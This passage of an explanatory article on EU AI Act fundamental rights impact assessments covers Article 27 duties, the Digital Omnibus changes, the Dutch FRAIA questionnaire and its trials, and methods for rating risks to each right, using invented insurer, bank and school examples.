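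To use this permission, the lender must show that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must hide people's identities as far as possible, restrict and record access, and keep the data from other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, or sooner if their retention period ends. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission had proposed allowing such use where "necessary", and the Council and Parliament raised this to "strictly necessary". In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi still counts the change among those that weaken or complicate safeguards.

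Two of the conditions could make bias harder to find. If no other party may see the data, the lender has to run tests on an outside auditor's behalf. If the lender deletes the data after a correction, it can't use them to repeat the test a year later, although bias can return in a new form, as it did in Amsterdam's welfare pilot. These drawbacks are reasonable because the conditions protect people's ethnicity and health records, but a team should plan its later tests before it deletes anything.

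Article 4a also creates no duty to look for bias. The lender's duties as a deployer remain the same, and a company whose chatbot isn't high-risk may choose whether to test it for religious bias.

### Who must assess the effects on rights

Article 27 covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score borrowers or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The original wording, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, makes one exception, for critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The Act classes AI systems that rank job applicants as high-risk, but a private company that uses one isn't on the list, so it would not have to write an assessment even if the system ranked immigrants below citizens.

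An invented health insurer shows what the others must write. It plans to use a system it has bought to propose premiums.

| What Article 27 asks for | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| How the deployer will use the system | To propose a premium for each new customer |
| For how long and how often | From March, about 400 times a day |
| Whom it is likely to affect | Applicants and the children on their policies |
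| The specific risks of harm to them | People who have had cancer may get premiums they can't pay |
| How humans will oversee it | An underwriter checks every premium above €300 a month |
| What happens if the harm occurs, including how people can complain | The insurer recalculates within two weeks and refunds the difference |

The insurer must update these answers if they change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider.

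The deployer must send the completed form to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27* shows. Public bodies must also put a summary in an EU database. The deployer doesn't need the authority's approval, and Article 27 doesn't forbid it to go ahead after finding a serious risk. Data protection law is stricter, because an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before it starts.

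The penalty for a poor assessment is also unclear. Article 27 is not on the 2024 Act's list of duties that carry the €15 million fine, so the penalty depends on each country's own rules. An authority with enough staff to read the insurer's form could still ask questions or investigate the system.

The official template for the fundamental rights impact assessment is still a draft. The Commission's AI Office wrote it with input from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, and the Commission published it on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the public can comment until 15 January 2027, and some deployers will test the draft on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version.

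Critics find the duty too weak. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025) objects to its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. *Proposing PaFRIA* points out that the Act only suggests involving stakeholders, in a recital, which explains the law but isn't binding. The insurer could complete all six rows without speaking to anyone who has had cancer. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that AI can affect rights beyond the 23 the Act identifies.

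### A shortcut through data protection

Many of these organisations already write a data protection impact assessment, which EU law requires when the use of personal data could put people at high risk. Under the original Article 27, the rights assessment was to "complement" it. Since the Omnibus, a deployer may refer to the relevant parts of the data protection assessment or copy them into the rights assessment.

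This saves work, but the older assessment may contain little about other rights. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero concludes from existing practice that data protection assessments cover those rights only to a limited extent. The insurer's older form might explain in detail how the company stores medical records but never mention that someone could lose her insurance.

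Campaigners disagree about how serious this is. EDRi wants to watch whether the cross-references become a shortcut that reduces the assessment to data protection. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) recommended cross-references, and in *AI Omnibus* it welcomes the result because deployers must still carry out a rights assessment, which some companies had wanted to remove altogether. Much will depend on the template, since a form that asks about each right in turn would make it hard to fill the assessment with text about data security. The 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, tries to combine both assessments.

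### Assessing a finished system

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system in October and plans to start using it in January. While writing its rights assessment in December, it notices that recent immigrants get low scores because the provider trained the model on customers with ten years of payment records. The bank can cancel the launch, have staff decide those applications, or ask the provider for a better version. It can't retrain the model, and it has already signed the contract. The provider could have collected other data two years earlier, but Article 27 doesn't apply to providers.

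At the design stage, providers must check their data and manage foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and they must describe known risks in the instructions for use. But a provider can't know what every bank will do with a low score. The instructions need to include results for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a bank may learn from its own customers that the system works poorly for some groups.

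This gap is smaller for an organisation that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, because it is both provider and deployer and can answer both sets of questions before training begins. Buyers can also start early, because the law sets only a deadline for the assessment. A bank that wrote its assessment before choosing a supplier could make results for recent migrants a condition of the contract.

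The Omnibus adds another problem with timing. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This spares companies from having to redesign old products immediately, but it also gives them a reason to leave a faulty design alone. A provider that replaced a biased label in 2028 might have to bring the whole system into line with the Act, while a competitor that kept its own biased label would not.

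### The Dutch questionnaire, part by part

In 2021, before the AI Act existed, Utrecht University wrote a questionnaire on rights for the Dutch interior ministry. It is called the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) in English and IAMA in Dutch. It covers simple rule-based programs as well as AI. A team answers the questions together in a series of meetings.

The table follows an invented town that wants to predict which pupils will leave school without a diploma, so that coaches can offer help.

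| Part | What it asks | The town's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What problem is there, what is the legal basis, and who is responsible? | Sixty pupils left without a diploma last year, and coaches heard of most of them too late |
| 2A. Data | Where do the data come from, and how good are they? | From attendance records, which some schools keep more carefully than others |
| 2B. Algorithm | What kind is it, how accurate is it, and can people understand it? | Ten rules that a coach can read |
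| 3. Use | What will people do with the results, and who checks them? | A coach phones the family. Nobody has decided whether teachers will see the score |
| 4. Rights | Which rights does it affect, and can the town justify that? | Privacy, education and equal treatment |

In the fourth part, the team works through seven steps. It lists the rights affected, looks up any specific laws that protect them, and judges how serious the interference is. It then states its aims and asks whether the algorithm would achieve them, whether a less harmful method would also work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining interference.

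The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. If coaches can phone every family whose child has missed ten days of school, the town doesn't need the algorithm, and nobody has to weigh pupils' privacy against their chances of graduating. If the team finds that the effect on rights is disproportionate, it has reason to change or stop the project, but a favourable finding doesn't mean that the town should go ahead.

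Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026) reports that a new version of the IAMA appeared in February 2026, based on users' experience and aligned with the AI Act. Utrecht University wrote it with the research firm Dialogic. Dialogic's *Impact assessment mensenrechten en algoritmes (IAMA)* describes the assessment as a tool for discussion and decisions at an early stage, meant to prevent hasty use of an algorithm.

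### Fifteen trials

*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) evaluated fifteen trials of the 2021 version of FRAIA, most of them with municipalities, provinces and national agencies. The interior ministry had at first invited only municipalities, but too few applied.

The standard format took five hours, usually over two or three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. The discussion of rights came last and took one of the five hours. Five hours was plenty for many teams, but others, especially those that still had choices to make, ran out of time and could discuss data quality only in the abstract.

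Between three and twenty people attended each session, though the evaluation recommends four to eight. Participants included lawyers, privacy officers, data scientists, managers and outside developers. "Citizen" is one of the 51 roles the evaluation lists, but the list omits duplicates, so it doesn't show how many citizens attended. Some organisations asked what a citizens' panel would add.

Participants liked the discussions, and the sceptics among them said afterwards that they were pleasantly surprised. Participants learned how colleagues had made decisions and became more aware of rights. One said the process had revealed things the organisation "needs to take action on". In some trials the team found no effect on fundamental rights, but found ethical problems so serious that it had to take the case back to the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues warn that a questionnaire about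 rights won't always catch such problems.

The evaluation gives no example of an algorithm that a team changed or abandoned as a result. Such examples were unlikely, because almost all the algorithms were already finished or in use. It also relied on people's opinions of the process, and Utrecht University in principle didn't see the completed forms. The praise also calls for caution because the university wrote the questionnaire, offers training in it, supervised about half of the trials and helped to write the evaluation. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations volunteered, so the trials probably left out both reluctant officials and the most controversial systems.

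The trials also show why teams start late. An outside developer complained of "a risk of a catch-22", because many answers aren't clear early in a project. But some questions can be answered early. The town, for example, can ask whether phone calls would be enough before anyone writes code. Straatman and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance who will receive the form and whether it will inform a decision to go ahead. Not all organisations had thought about their purpose beforehand, and for some the trial became more of an introduction to the questionnaire.

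### Rating each right separately

The Dutch form includes a question about how serious an interference is, but many participants wanted help answering it. Mantelero offers a more detailed method. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) proposes the main elements of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) adapts the approach for researchers applying for EU funding.

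A team first plans the assessment and identifies which rights the system could affect. It then rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, using four indicators. The probability of harm and the number of people exposed together give the likelihood. The gravity of the harm and the effort needed to repair it give the severity. The health insurer's ratings might look like this:

| Right | Probability | People exposed | Gravity | Effort to repair |
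|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium | Very high | High |
| Data protection | Low | Very high | Medium | Medium |

The insurer might rate the risk as high for non-discrimination and medium for data protection, then look for measures that reduce each one. The method doesn't turn the ratings into numbers or average them across rights, so better passwords can't make up for premiums that exclude cancer survivors. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, safeguards of any kind can lower a system's single score.

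Including the effort needed to repair a harm is a strength, because a wrong premium that the insurer refunds within a week is less serious than one that leaves a person without treatment. The number of people exposed is a more doubtful indicator, because a serious harm can get a lower rating when it affects few people, as happens on Australia's scale for discrimination. A team should look at the gravity column by itself before combining it with anything else.

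The 2026 note "does not constitute official EU guidance", cites websites last visited in early 2024, and doesn't mention the Omnibus. But it covers research proposals, while the AI Act exempts research and development before a system reaches the market. Under the note, ethics reviewers should ask for an assessment if a proposal lacks one. This timing is useful because a scientist who still needs the grant has a good reason to change the design. For deployers, Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority released a free program in October 2026 that also rates four indicators for each right.

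Two international bodies have published methods with a wider reach. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment (2023) is mainly for governments that buy AI. It starts with questions about the project and the people it could affect, then covers principles such as fairness, privacy and sustainability, including matters that no court would treat as a right. HUDERIA, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024, concentrates on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It starts with an analysis of the context to determine whether a full assessment is worthwhile, and has a separate component for talking to affected people. Assessors then judge the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of each harm, much as Mantelero does, and plan how to reduce it. Neither method is binding in itself, so their influence depends on whether governments require them.

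### Whether rights can be scored and traded off

Supporters of scoring point out that nobody can fix everything at once. An insurer with two engineers and nine possible harms has to choose where to begin, and a written rating lets others see and challenge the choice. Courts also weigh rights against each other, and the EU's Charter allows limits on most rights if they are necessary and proportionate. The Omnibus, for example, bans AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators accepted that this restricts free expression and the freedom to run a business. To keep the restriction proportionate, they limited the ban on intimate images to realistic pictures of identifiable people, which excludes cartoons.

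The legal philosopher Robert Alexy has even written such weighing as a formula. In its simplest form,

W = I₁ / I₂,

where I₁ is how seriously a measure interferes with one right, and I₂ is how seriously another right would suffer without the measure. A light interference counts as 1, a moderate one as 2 and a serious one as 4. If W is above 1, the first right prevails. Suppose the school model would seriously harm pupils' privacy and, because phone calls work nearly as well, do little for their education. Then W = 4 / 1 = 4, and the town should drop it.

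Opponents reply that the numbers are not real measurements, because the result depends on which number is assigned to each level. Suppose two systems are each rated for three rights. System A gets low, low and very high, and system B gets medium, medium and high. If the four levels count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, A averages 2.0 and B averages 2.3, so B looks worse. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, A averages 3.3 and B averages 2.7, so A looks worse. No fact about rights shows which set of numbers is correct. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, also cannot be traded off at all.

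This objection rules out totals and averages, but ratings such as "high" and "medium" can still rank problems that affect the same right. These ratings also depend on a choice, as the numbers did, because someone has to decide whether a high probability and a medium exposure make a high or a medium likelihood. If a team publishes its reasons for each rating, readers can at least identify the step they disagree with.

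Ratings also can't show whether lower premiums for a thousand healthy customers justify a higher one for a woman who has had cancer. Skoric, Sileno and Ghebreab argue in *Human rights in AI impact assessment* that the central questions in the debate about AI are what such trade-offs are and how people perceive and handle them, and that answering these questions takes political and legal judgement as well as technical knowledge. Under Article 27 the insurer makes that judgement itself, although it profits from the system, and the woman has no right to take part.
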